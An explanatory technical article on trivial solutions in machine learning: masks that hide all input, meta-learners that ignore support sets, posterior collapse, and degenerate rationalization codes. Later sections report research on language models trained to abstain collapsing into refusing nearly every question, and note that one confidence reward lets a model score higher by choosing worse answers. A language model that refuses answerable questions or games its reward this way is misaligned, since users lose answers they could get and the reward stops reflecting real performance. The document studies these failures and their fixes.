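# When a learner masks out everything: trivial solutions in meta-training with distractors

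## Episodes, distractors, masks and trivial solutions

A machine-learning system usually receives more input than its task needs. A photograph has a background, a web search returns pages on other subjects, and a folder of training pictures contains some that show the wrong thing. Researchers call these irrelevant items distractors and train systems to give them little weight. A system trained this way can learn to ignore all its input, including the part it needs, and still get a fairly good training score. A solution that scores well on the training objective without using the relevant input is called a trivial solution.

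"Masking out everything" describes a failure that has several names. Researchers in meta-learning, who train models to pick up new tasks quickly, call it memorization, and those who build models that compress data into a short internal code call it posterior collapse. A wider literature uses "shortcut learning", a term that, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), Geirhos and colleagues coined in 2020 for the tendency of deep networks to exploit surface regularities instead of the structure of the intended task. These terms overlap but don't mean exactly the same thing. A network that identifies boats by the water around them takes a shortcut, but its answer still depends on the picture, whereas a network with a trivial solution in the sense used here would give the same answer for any picture.

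### One episode of meta-training

Meta-training means training a model on many small tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) motivates this with a collection that has only ten pictures of each animal, eight of them for training, which is too few to train an ordinary classifier. But telling cats from dogs takes much the same skills as telling cats from horses (finding the animal, recognising noses and ears, following the silhouette), and a model can learn them by training on many pairs of animals.

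Each small task is an episode. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) illustrates one with goldfish and sharks, two animals the learner has not seen before. The learner receives a few labelled pictures of each, which form the support set. It also receives unlabelled pictures, some of goldfish or sharks and many of something else, with nothing to mark which are which. The learner then has to classify a new batch of goldfish and shark pictures, the query set, and is scored only on that batch. The unlabelled pictures of other things are the distractors, and they carry no information about the right answers.

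In the experiments, each episode had five classes to tell apart and five distractor classes. During training, the unlabeled pile held five pictures of each class, so 25 of its 50 pictures were useful. In most tests, it held twenty pictures of each class. Test episodes used classes that Ren and colleagues had kept out of training.

Meta-training has an inner loop and an outer loop. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (Rajendran, Irpan and Jang, 2020) describes how the inner loop adapts the learner to a single episode using the support set, while the outer loop scores the adapted model on the query set and changes how the inner loop adapts. Here φ is whatever the outer loop learns, and S and Q are an episode's support and query sets. The inner loop turns φ and S into a model θ(φ, S), and the outer loop looks for the φ that minimises the average loss of θ(φ, S) on Q over all training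 episodes. After meta-training, φ stays fixed and only the inner loop runs. The inner loop need not involve gradient steps. In the simplest model that Ren and colleagues consider, it averages the numerical representations of the labelled goldfish, does the same for the sharks, and assigns each query picture to the nearer average.

The outer loop minimizes only the loss on Q. If some φ achieves a low loss while the inner loop leaves S or the pile unused, the objective has no term that penalizes that φ.

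The unlabelled pictures could improve those averages, but the distractors among the pictures would make them less accurate. A mask reduces this problem by multiplying each item by a learned number between 0 and 1. A picture with a mask value of 0.9 counts almost in full towards the goldfish average, while one with 0.02 hardly counts. Ren and colleagues built a masked clustering model that derives these numbers from a picture's distance to each average. Other systems mask pixels. *MaDi* (2023), a method for agents that act on camera images, starts with all mask values close to 0.5, which turns the whole view grey. After 20,000 time steps, the mask already dims distractions and leaves the relevant objects visible. A mask can also multiply the losses on individual training examples.

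Coverage is the share of items that a mask keeps or, for a model that may decline to answer, the share of questions that it answers. A closed mask is zero, or nearly zero, on every item, so its coverage is close to zero. In the goldfish episode, a closed mask over the pile would leave the learner with only its few labelled pictures. The query score might still be decent because the learner can use those pictures, which is one reason the fault is easy to miss. But if the pile contained only distractors, closing the mask would be correct.

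### A definition in terms of information

Mutual information measures how much the value of one variable tells about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and reports the result truthfully. The report removes all the uncertainty about the toss, which amounts to one bit. If the person reports on a different coin instead, the report removes none, and the mutual information is zero. The formula is

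I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. With a truthful report, two pairs occur (heads and "heads", tails and "tails"), each with probability 1/2. Independent variables would give each of them only 1/4, so the ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, and the sum comes to one bit. With a report on the other coin every ratio is 1 and every logarithm 0.

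Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known, and it can be completely different from I(X; Y). *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of two fair coins, X and Z, with Y recording whether they differ. X alone provides no information about Y, but X determines Y once Z is known, so I(X; Y | Z) is one bit. Few-shot classification can have the same structure. If the classes are renumbered at random between episodes, so that goldfish are class 1 in one and class 2 in the next, neither a query picture nor the support set is enough to identify the query's class number, but the two together are.

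For this reason the formal definition holds everything else fixed. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, say that a meta-learner has completely memorized its training tasks when

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0,

where ŷ is the prediction, D the support set, x the query input and θ the parameters from meta-training. In words: once the query picture and the trained model are given, the support set tells nothing more about what the model will predict. The definition carries over to other settings if D stands for whichever input is supposed to matter and x for all the rest. A trivial solution is then a model that satisfies this equation and also scores well on its training objective.

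A closed mask over D guarantees the equation, because it multiplies D by zero and the rest of the model receives the same input whatever D contains. With an open mask the equation may still hold, since later layers can disregard what the mask lets through. Yin and colleagues add that the failure does harm only when I(y; D | x), the information that D holds about the true answer y, is much larger than the information it holds about the prediction. For a distractor both quantities are zero, so the model loses nothing by ignoring it.

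The definition can fail when inputs duplicate each other. Janzing and colleagues point out that if X is a copy of Z, then I(X; Y | Z) is zero even when X strongly influences Y. For example, a classifier might use only the pictures in a data set where every picture has a caption naming the animal. Given the caption, the picture adds no information about the prediction, even though the classifier based its prediction on the picture. Observation alone cannot reveal this influence, so someone has to intervene, for instance by pairing a picture of a shark with the caption "goldfish" and checking whether the prediction changes.

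Researchers can measure how well a model scores without the relevant input by withholding that input during training or testing. Such a model is called a blind baseline, and a trivial solution can match its score. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) describes a network trained on the eight answer panels of visual puzzles without seeing the puzzles. Guessing gives 12.5%, but a strong enough model can exploit statistical regularities among the answer choices.

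### Three situations behind the same closed mask

Low coverage together with an acceptable training score can come about in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The closed mask, which gives every example zero weight, may be the true optimum of the objective. Suppose a learner chooses a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each training example and minimises Σ vᵢℓᵢ, where the losses ℓᵢ are positive. The sum reaches its minimum, zero, when every weight is zero. Self-paced learning, which starts with easy examples and admits harder ones later, avoids this by adding the term −λ Σ vᵢ, which *Robust Sparse Coding via Self-Paced Learning* (2017) gives in its original form. Each example then contributes vᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ), so the best choice is to keep examples with a loss below λ and drop the others. If λ is below every loss, the closed mask is optimal again.

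Variational autoencoders behave similarly. These models compress each input into a short code and reconstruct the input from it, while a penalty with weight β discourages the code from carrying information. In posterior collapse, the code carries no information. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) shows that in a linear version of such a model, whenever the fully collapsed solution is a local minimum, it is also the global minimum. Collapse was complete at a β of roughly 14 on a synthetic data set, and it appeared at around 5 on images of handwritten digits. A better optimiser would only find the collapsed solution more reliably, so the objective has to change.

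In other cases the closed mask is slightly worse than the optimum but much easier to learn. According to research reviewed in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), the features a network uses depend both on how well they predict the labels and on how easily the network can extract them. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this as a matter of description length. A learner adopts a more complicated solution only when its better predictions save more bits over the whole dataset than the solution adds in description length. In a hypothetical case where the complicated solution takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.01 bits per example, the learner would adopt it only after 100,000 examples. More data can therefore move the learner to the complicated solution, and so can tasks on which the simple solution scores badly. For example, randomly renumbering the classes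 makes memorization score badly.

Training can also fail to reach an open mask that would score clearly better. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019) proved in *The Usual Suspects?* that this kind of failure is possible in an autoencoder whose decoder, the part that does the reconstructing, is even slightly nonlinear. For some data sets, the best solution reconstructs every training example perfectly, but there is also a bad local minimum in which the code contains no information.

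A language model that can abstain can also get stuck, though not in a true minimum. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for none. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ), or 82% for λ = 4.5. Gradient training can instead drift towards answering nothing. One condition for this is that answering every question would score below zero on average. The mean reward then rises towards zero, which looks like progress on a training curve, while the share of questions answered collapses. In live tests, the models stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions they could demonstrably still solve. Escape is possible in principle but takes exponentially long, because the gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), where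 p is the probability of answering. This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Che and colleagues propose leaving the scoring of abstention out of training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and a threshold is used only at deployment to decide which answers to withhold.

Comparing training losses helps to tell the situations apart. If a model whose mask is forced open has a higher loss after proper training than the model with the closed mask, the objective is at fault. If the losses are nearly equal, the model probably closed its mask because that was easier to learn. If the open model's loss is clearly lower, training got stuck. The right remedy depends on the cause. Dai and colleagues note that letting an autoencoder learn its noise level, rather than fixing it too high, prevents the collapse that the excessive value causes, but the bad local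 minimum they describe remains. They also describe a collapse that needs no remedy, in which the model switches off only the parts of the code that it does not need.

The categories in this scheme are less distinct in practice. A decoder powerful enough to model the data on its own can score well even when the code carries no information. Dai and colleagues count this among the properties of the global minimum, although it looks equally like an easy solution.

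### Overfitting, distraction and model collapse

In ordinary overfitting, a model fits the particular examples in its training set and does poorly on new ones. A meta-learner that has memorized its tasks can do well on new examples from those tasks, as Yin and colleagues stress, but it fails on new tasks. Standard measures against overfitting, such as penalising large weights, did not solve the problem in their experiments. Rajendran and colleagues distinguish "memorization overfitting", where the support set has no effect on the prediction, from "learner overfitting", where the model uses the support set but in a way that works only on the training tasks. Learner overfitting is closer to ordinary overfitting.

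The opposite error is a mask that is too open, so that distractors mislead the model. In *Back to the Question* (2026), a model that answers multiple-choice questions about a target image reached 51.4% accuracy when five irrelevant images accompanied the target. Further training raised accuracy to 64.1%, or to 67.0% with an added penalty for any change in the answer probabilities when distractors are added. A model that ignored every image, including the target, would incur no such penalty. The other part of the objective, the ordinary loss for wrong answers, rules out this solution, but only to the extent that the questions can't be answered without seeing the target.

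"Model collapse" is a separate problem, in which generative models decline when trained on data from earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 publications on it and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. One concerns the loss of rare kinds of data and is sometimes called "coverage collapse", though "coverage" here has nothing to do with masks. A closed mask can arise in a single training run with no synthetic data.

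## How an objective comes to reward masking everything

A designer can often calculate before training whether masking out every input will score best. The result depends on what the objective counts: correctly sorted inputs, a penalty for each input kept, a penalty for refusing to answer, or only the final answer.

### When distractors dominate the score

Suppose someone labels ten inputs, one as relevant and nine as distractors, and scores a mask by the share of inputs it correctly keeps or removes. A mask that removes everything handles the nine distractors correctly and scores 90%. A mask that keeps the relevant input and two distractors handles eight inputs correctly and scores 80%. The second mask is far more useful, because it gives the rest of the model the input it needs, but it scores lower.

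More generally, suppose there are r relevant inputs and d distractors, and the mask keeps a share h of the relevant inputs and a share f of the distractors. It handles rh + d(1 − f) inputs correctly, while a closed mask, which keeps nothing, handles d correctly. The mask beats the closed one only if rh > df, or h/f > d/r. With nine distractors for each relevant input, it must keep relevant inputs at more than nine times the rate at which it keeps distractors. A half-trained mask that keeps 60% of relevant inputs and 10% of distractors already favors relevant inputs, but it scores 87%, and closing it would raise the score to 90%.

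Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on relevant inputs and the accuracy on distractors, which gives (h + 1 − f)/2. The closed mask now scores 50%. The mask that keeps two distractors gets 100% on the relevant input and 7/9 on the distractors, or 89% overall, and the half-trained mask gets 75%. Any mask with h > f scores higher than the closed mask, however many distractors there are.

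A training loss can do the same by weighting each relevant input by 1/r and each distractor by 1/d. Keeping an input that has probability p of being relevant then lowers the expected loss when p/r > (1 − p)/d, or p > r/(r + d). In the example, the mask should keep any input with more than a 10% chance of being relevant, whereas the unweighted score requires more than 50%. The lower threshold lets more distractors through, which is worthwhile only if missing a relevant input is about nine times as harmful as admitting a distractor. Balanced accuracy is also 50% for a fully open mask and for a random one, so it should be reported with a coverage figure.

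A single score can hide the same fault in language models that can decline to answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the better hallucination rate (the share of all questions answered wrongly), at 0.05% against 8%. The second has the better accuracy, at 72% against about 5%. Because the hallucination rate counts only wrong answers, a model that answers nothing gets a perfect score, and withholding answers at random also improves the rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore report coverage and the error rate among answered questions separately, and compare models at equal coverage.

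### When keeping an input costs too much

Balanced scoring needs labels that mark the relevant inputs, and many learned masks have none. Designers train these masks on the error of the final prediction plus a charge for each input kept, since without a charge the mask could simply stay open. The usual loss is

cross-entropy + λk,

where k is the number of inputs kept and λ the charge for each. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q, with q the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

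With a closed mask, the model can do no better than predict how common each label is, and its cross-entropy equals H(Y), the entropy of the label. With a set S of k inputs, the lowest possible cross-entropy is H(Y | S), the entropy that remains once those inputs are known. The closed mask wins if

H(Y) < H(Y | S) + λk.

The difference H(Y) − H(Y | S) is the mutual information I(S; Y), so the condition becomes λk > I(S; Y). If this holds for every set the mask could keep, the closed mask optimizes the objective.

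A label that takes two values equally often has an entropy of one bit, or ln 2 = 0.693 in the natural-log units of most training code. No set of inputs can provide more information about the label than that. If the model needs one input to determine the label, the closed mask has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.693. If it needs five, the limit is 0.693/5 = 0.139. These are the highest possible limits, because they assume the inputs fully determine the label. An input that predicts the label with 80% accuracy provides only 0.193, so a λ of 0.2 is enough to mask it. Rare labels also lower the limit. If only one example in ten is positive, the entropy is 0.325, and the limit for five inputs drops to 0.065.

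Masks are harder to learn when inputs are informative only in combination. In the example of two coins, where the label indicates whether they differ, the pair provides 0.693 nats of information about the label and is worth keeping at any λ below 0.347. But the first coin alone provides none, so a learner that unmasks one input at a time incurs a penalty of λ at the first step with no benefit. With soft masks, a network can also reduce the penalty without removing information. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the mask values, the network can halve every value and double the weights applied to the masked inputs, which halves the penalty and leaves the predictions unchanged. A low sum is then weak evidence that little information gets through. The same trade-off arises for agents penalized for what they observe, an approach known as information gating.

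Lowering λ helps, but the right value depends on how much information the inputs hold, which the designer seldom knows. It is easier to set a limit on how much the mask can keep without penalty. Researchers use such limits in selective rationalization, where one network, the generator, picks a few words from a text and a second, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) penalizes only words beyond a limit s, through the term max(k − s, 0), where k is the number of words kept. Because keeping s words adds no penalty, a mask that hides every word can at best tie with one that keeps s words.

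*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses another common form of the penalty, λ₁|k/l − s|, where l is the length of the text and s is now the target share of the text to keep. The penalty is λ₁s for a mask that hides everything and zero for a mask that keeps exactly the target share.

With either budget, the designer has to guess how much of the input is relevant. Liu and colleagues tested the standard method on beer reviews and compared the words it chose with those marked by people, using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The score was 48.8 with a target of 10%, 72.1 with 20% and 65.7 with 30%. According to *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, people mark about 18% of the words in such reviews. A target share also forces the mask to let distractors through when a text contains nothing relevant.

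A penalty can instead rise without limit as a mask approaches hiding everything or hiding nothing. *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2022) uses such a penalty in ADIOS, which learns image representations without labels. ADIOS trains an encoder to give a partly hidden image the same representation as the complete one, and trains a masking network to hide whatever makes this hardest. The masking network produces several masks for each image, and their values sum to 1 at every pixel. Shi and colleagues note a trivial solution in which one mask hides everything and the others hide nothing. Hiding the whole image makes the encoder's task as hard as possible, but leaves it nothing to learn from.

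Their penalty for each mask is

p = 1 / sin(πm̄),

where m̄ is the average mask value over the image. It equals 1 at m̄ = 0.5, 3.2 at 0.1 and 31.8 at 0.01, and it goes to infinity as the mask approaches all zeros or all ones. The curve is symmetrical, so an average of 0.99 costs as much as one of 0.01. Since the masks share out the pixels, the average penalty is lowest when all have equal shares, for example a quarter of the image each if there are four. The penalty therefore contains a guess about size too, although a small weight on it lets the content of the image matter more.

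Shi and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive version of ADIOS, which applies one randomly chosen mask. Adding it to the training method BYOL raised accuracy on a set of 100 image classes from 74.3% to 80.8%, but adding it to another method, SimCLR, lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 76.1%. Both comparisons measure the whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty. The penalty also doesn't stop the encoder from giving every image the same representation, which is another trivial solution. SimCLR prevents this by pushing the representations of different images apart.

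### When refusing is too cheap

A model that may decline to answer masks questions instead of inputs. Suppose it receives 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and a for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, so abstaining pays when

p < (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

Abstaining on everything is optimal when the model's chance of answering correctly, p, is no higher than this break-even point on any question. If a model can't tell its easy questions from its hard ones, p is the same for every question and equals its average accuracy, so abstaining on everything becomes optimal once that average falls below the break-even point. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the break-even point is 0.5, as *TIAR* (2026) also derives.

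In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the other two rewards at 1 and −1 and varied *a*. They trained two language models, with about 2 and 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Without the option to abstain, the smaller model answered 46.8% correctly and the larger 67.5%. The table shows the break-even points and the share of test questions on which each trained model chose "I don't know".

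| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Smaller model abstains | Larger model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The simple rule fits the smaller model well. Its accuracy, 46.8%, lies between the break-even points for −0.25 and 0, and its abstentions jump from 7% to 78% between those two values. The larger model's accuracy is above all four break-even points, and its abstentions rise more gently. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain the jump. One of the metrics that Jha and colleagues use, "abstention recall", divides abstentions by abstentions plus wrong answers, so the model that answered nothing scores 100%.

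But the outcome does not depend on the reward alone. Jha and colleagues first taught the smaller model to say "I don't know" to medical questions it had got wrong. When they then trained it with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on only 5% of medical questions, even though its accuracy was below the break-even point of 55%. On mathematics problems, the same preparation led to 96.1% abstention at a reward of 0. Without preparation, and with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained on the mathematics problems, because it had almost never done so before training and reinforcement learning can't reward a response that never occurs.

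*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports experiments that raised the penalty for errors. Models trained with a penalty below a certain threshold kept answering, including on most problems where their initial chance of success was below break-even. At four times the threshold, the trained model abstained even on problems it had always solved. Break-even accuracy at that penalty was 90%, but the model reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other on the problems it answered. The "race" is between how often the model is right and how often it answers, both of which change during training. In one run where the model kept answering, accuracy passed break-even within 40 steps.

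Che and colleagues, whose models stopped answering within ten steps, traced the cause with a control experiment. They followed 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model still got right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they removed the reward signal from a separate set of hard questions and changed nothing else, the probability stayed at 1.000. Penalties on hard questions had therefore stopped the model from answering easy ones. Refusing every question was not the optimum in these tests, though a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed as quickly and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps before recovering.

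The training algorithm can also change the penalty that the designer set. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples a group of G responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues show that when one response in the group is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's rescaled reward is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Answering then breaks even at a 50% chance of being correct, instead of the 82% that the designer intended with λ = 4.5. A model in this state therefore learns to give answers that the penalty was meant to discourage.

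Some models do learn to abstain in moderation. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewards of 1, 0 and −1 kept abstention at a meaningful level, while a two-valued reward quickly drove it almost to zero. Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their own results, because the penalty in *TruthRL* is only 1 and they think it plausible that answering everything raised the score on its training data. Even so, changing the reward is a poor way to control abstention. Zhang and colleagues retrained a TruthRL model with different rewards for abstaining and found that its coverage barely changed.

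*TIAR* proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with difficulty. The reward is 1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. The break-even point is still 50%, but abstaining on a question the model always answers correctly now scores two points less than answering it, instead of one point less. This makes blanket refusal much less rewarding. However, the success rate is calculated from the model's own attempts, so it can't be calculated for a question the model has stopped attempting.

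An alternative is to fix how much the model answers. This is the approach of selective classification, which grew out of work on a "reject option" by Chow in the 1950s. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, describe a network with a prediction f(x) and a selection value g(x) between 0 and 1. Coverage is the average of g(x), written φ. Selective risk is the average loss on the selected examples:

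R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) g(x)] / φ.

Minimising the risk R alone favours a nearly closed mask, because a model that answers only its easiest example can have zero risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore choose a target coverage c and minimise R + λ max(0, c − φ)², where φ is the actual coverage. They set λ to 32, so with a target of 70%, a coverage near zero adds about 32 × 0.7² = 15.7 to the loss. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so a nearly closed mask has a higher loss than guessing on every example.

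The network has another output, used only in training, that must classify every example, including those the mask leaves out. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that without this output, the network concentrates on a fraction c of the examples before it has learned useful features and tends to overfit to the wrong ones. On a standard set of small photographs, the error rate was 6.79% at full coverage and 0.32% at 70% coverage, compared with 0.42% for an ordinary network that answered only when its confidence was high. SelectiveNet meets its coverage target only approximately, answering 80.2% of test images when the target was 75%, so Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the coverage afterwards by choosing a cut-off for g(x) on unlabelled images.

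In the same year, Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, put a price on abstention in an image classifier. Their "deep abstaining classifier" has an extra output a, the probability of abstaining, and its loss on one example is

(1 − a)e + α ln[1/(1 − a)],

where e is the cross-entropy over the real classes. If α is zero, the classifier can set a to 1 and pay nothing. With a positive α, the second term grows without limit as a approaches 1, so complete abstention is never optimal, but near-complete abstention can be. For a fixed e greater than α, the loss is lowest at 1 − a = α/e. An untrained network with ten classes has an e of about 2.3. If α is 0.023, its best choice is to answer with a weight of 1%, which cuts the loss from 2.3 to about 0.13.

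Thulasidasan and colleagues make use of this. They train without abstention for the first 20 epochs (passes through the data), then introduce it with a low α and raise α steadily. In one test they put a smudge on 10% of the training images and gave those images random labels. At first the classifier abstained on all but the easiest images. As α rose, it classified more images, until it abstained on only about 10% of the training data, nearly all of it smudged. After a later cut in the learning rate, it began to memorise the random labels.

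Both 2019 methods decide during training which examples to leave out. More recent work is mostly about how well a model ranks its answers at a given coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves an upper limit on the gap between a selective classifier and an ideal one. This limit is the sum of label noise, error in the model's estimates, and the loss from ranking examples in the wrong order. Masking more examples helps with the ranking loss only to the extent that the ranking is good.

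Zhang and colleagues take abstention out of training. They train a language model only to answer correctly, then withhold answers whose estimated confidence falls below an adjustable cut-off. On three models and three sets of factual questions, the error rate at equal coverage was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The lead is narrow, with wins in 17 of 27 comparisons, but the operator can change the coverage at any time. An earlier comparison in the same work suggests why removing abstention from training does so little harm. Of the answers that TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a good confidence estimate applied to the untrained model. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

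The confidence report that Che and colleagues propose follows the same principle, but rewarding only accurate confidence can encourage worse answers. Suppose the reward is 1 − (Y − c)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that honestly reports its chance q of being right earns 1 − q(1 − q) on average. This is lowest at q = 0.5, so when q is below 0.5, the model can raise its score by choosing an answer less likely to be right and reporting lower confidence. Adding a reward for correct answers with a weight above 1 removes this incentive. With a weight of 2, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%.

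### When a nearly empty mask carries the answer

A mask can meet its coverage target and still keep the wrong inputs. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can happen in selective rationalization. The generator passes on a single comma for texts of one class and a single full stop for texts of the other. The predictor can then classify every text correctly just by checking which punctuation mark it received. Researchers call this failure degeneration.

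The penalty on kept words makes the problem worse. Suppose the two classes are balanced and each kept word adds 0.1 to the loss. Keeping five words that truly determine the class gives a total loss of 0.5, which is lower than the closed mask's 0.693. But the punctuation code gives a loss of only 0.1. A penalty low enough to prevent a closed mask can therefore still favour a one-symbol code.

In degeneration, the prediction still depends on the text, so it does not quite meet the formal definition of a trivial solution. The generator has to read the whole review to decide which punctuation mark to send. The mask fails, however, because it shows a comma instead of the words behind the decision.

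*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which identified the problem in 2019, traces it to a lack of control over the words left out. The kept words should be few and should suffice to predict the label, and the punctuation code meets both conditions. A third condition, comprehensiveness, excludes it: the remaining words must be clearly less informative about the label than the kept ones. To enforce this, a second predictor, the complement predictor, learns to classify the text from the left-out words, and the generator pays a penalty of

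max(Lₚ − L_c + h, 0),

where Lₚ is the loss of the ordinary predictor, L_c that of the complement predictor and h a required margin.

Suppose the full text determines a balanced label and h is 0.5. Under the punctuation code, both predictors have a loss near zero because the useful words are still in the remainder, so the penalty is 0.5. If the generator keeps the useful words, the complement predictor can only guess, so its loss is 0.693 and the penalty is zero. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proves that a selection meeting all three conditions is a global optimum of the combined loss. Training may still not find one, for example because the generator and the predictor can keep each other stuck on a poor selection, which is known as interlocking.

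The experiments tested a generator that is especially prone to degeneration because it receives a label predicted from the full text. On short beer reviews, from which it kept about eight words, the left-out words alone gave 85.8% accuracy, nearly the 87.0% from the kept words. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy to 73.6% from the left-out words, but only to 85.3% from the kept words. Two people who read only the left-out words judged the evidence insufficient in 54.0% of cases, compared with 43.5% for an older method.

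The repair clearly helps, but 73.6% is still far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The generator may still be using a partial code, or the reviews may repeat their verdict in more words than the generator is allowed to keep. The accuracy figure can't distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether complement control is enough.

Chang and colleagues proposed an alternative fix in the same year. One generator selects evidence for a class from texts that belong to it, a second selects evidence for that same class from texts that don't, and a discriminator has to tell their selections apart. If the first generator selects commas, the second can select them just as often, so they don't help the discriminator. But if a word such as "gross" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and only 2% of positive ones, the second generator can't select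 it as often as the first can. The first generator therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class. The proof of this assumes that words occur independently and that their order doesn't matter, which is not true of real text.

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, explain why the basic objective can't exclude such codes. It maximises the mutual information between the selected words and the label, which can be as high for a private code as for a real explanation. Their fix, which is lighter than adding a third network, is to replace some of the less important selected words with random ones during training, before the selection reaches the predictor. A code built on commas then no longer works reliably. This improved the overlap with human-marked evidence by up to 21% in relative terms.

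Liu and colleagues argue that the earlier fixes leave the underlying cause in place. A comma may be unrelated to the label in the original data, but the generator controls when the comma is sent, which creates a correlation between the two in the data the predictor receives. They also cite Zheng and colleagues (2022), who argued that some of the earlier methods aren't guaranteed to prevent degeneration.

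In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a generator to keep about 10% of each text without rewarding it for choosing useful words. A predictor trained on these arbitrary selections reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor's high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, and much of it may be ordinary overfitting.

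Liu and colleagues' attack test is more convincing. An additional network, the attacker, tries to select words from a text that make the trained predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review, and the predictor will classify the review as positive. Such attacks succeeded very often against the standard method. When they then trained the predictor to give all classes equal probability on the attacker's selections, the success rate fell to around 50%, close to chance.

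Adding this training to the standard method raised the overlap with human-marked words by 0.9 to 9.0 points on the three beer-review tasks. Adding it to a stronger method on hotel reviews raised the overlap by as little as 0.2 points. Each text experiment used a single random seed, so the smallest gains may be noise.

The problem persists with stronger language models. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared the standard method built on BERT, a pre-trained language model, with the same method built on a GRU, a simpler type of network. The overlap score was 32.0 with BERT and 41.8 with the GRU. They also counted texts where the prediction was right even though the generator had found at most 20% of the words that people marked, and at least 30% of its selection was punctuation and function words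 such as "the" or "of". With BERT, this happened in 47.7% of test texts. When they raised the required share of such words to 50%, the rate fell to 12.4%, so it depends heavily on the chosen threshold.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to the way BERT processes text. Each layer mixes information from the whole sentence into every word, and by the last layer the representations of different words are very similar, which makes it hard for the generator to distinguish an informative word from a comma. Their method uses the earlier layers as the generator, removes irrelevant words step by step, and uses the full text during training to constrain the predictor's output. It raised the overlap score by up to 17 points over earlier methods based on pre-trained models. Like most results on degeneration, this one relies heavily on beer reviews from a single website. Storek and colleagues report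 that the website has since had the dataset withdrawn.

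## Meta-learners that ignore the examples they are given

A learner can ignore an input even when the objective does not penalize using it. In meta-learning, this happens to the support set when the query alone is enough to solve every training task.

### One function for every task

Yin and colleagues trace the failure to how designers build training tasks. They call tasks mutually exclusive if no single function can solve them all, as when the designer randomly renumbers the classes between episodes. If goldfish are always class 1 and sharks always class 2, the tasks are non-mutually-exclusive, and an ordinary classifier can solve them without a support set.

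Yin and colleagues' main example is a model that estimates how far an object on a table has turned. Each task concerns one object, such as a particular sofa, and each label is the angle between the sofa's orientation in the picture and a reference orientation fixed for that sofa. A picture of an unfamiliar sofa doesn't show its reference orientation, so the learner can only work it out from the support set, which pairs other pictures of the same sofa with their angles. But if training covers just 50 objects, a network can learn to recognize each one and store its reference orientation. It then predicts the angle from the query picture alone. Its predictions are correct for new pictures of those 50 objects but no better than guesses for other objects.

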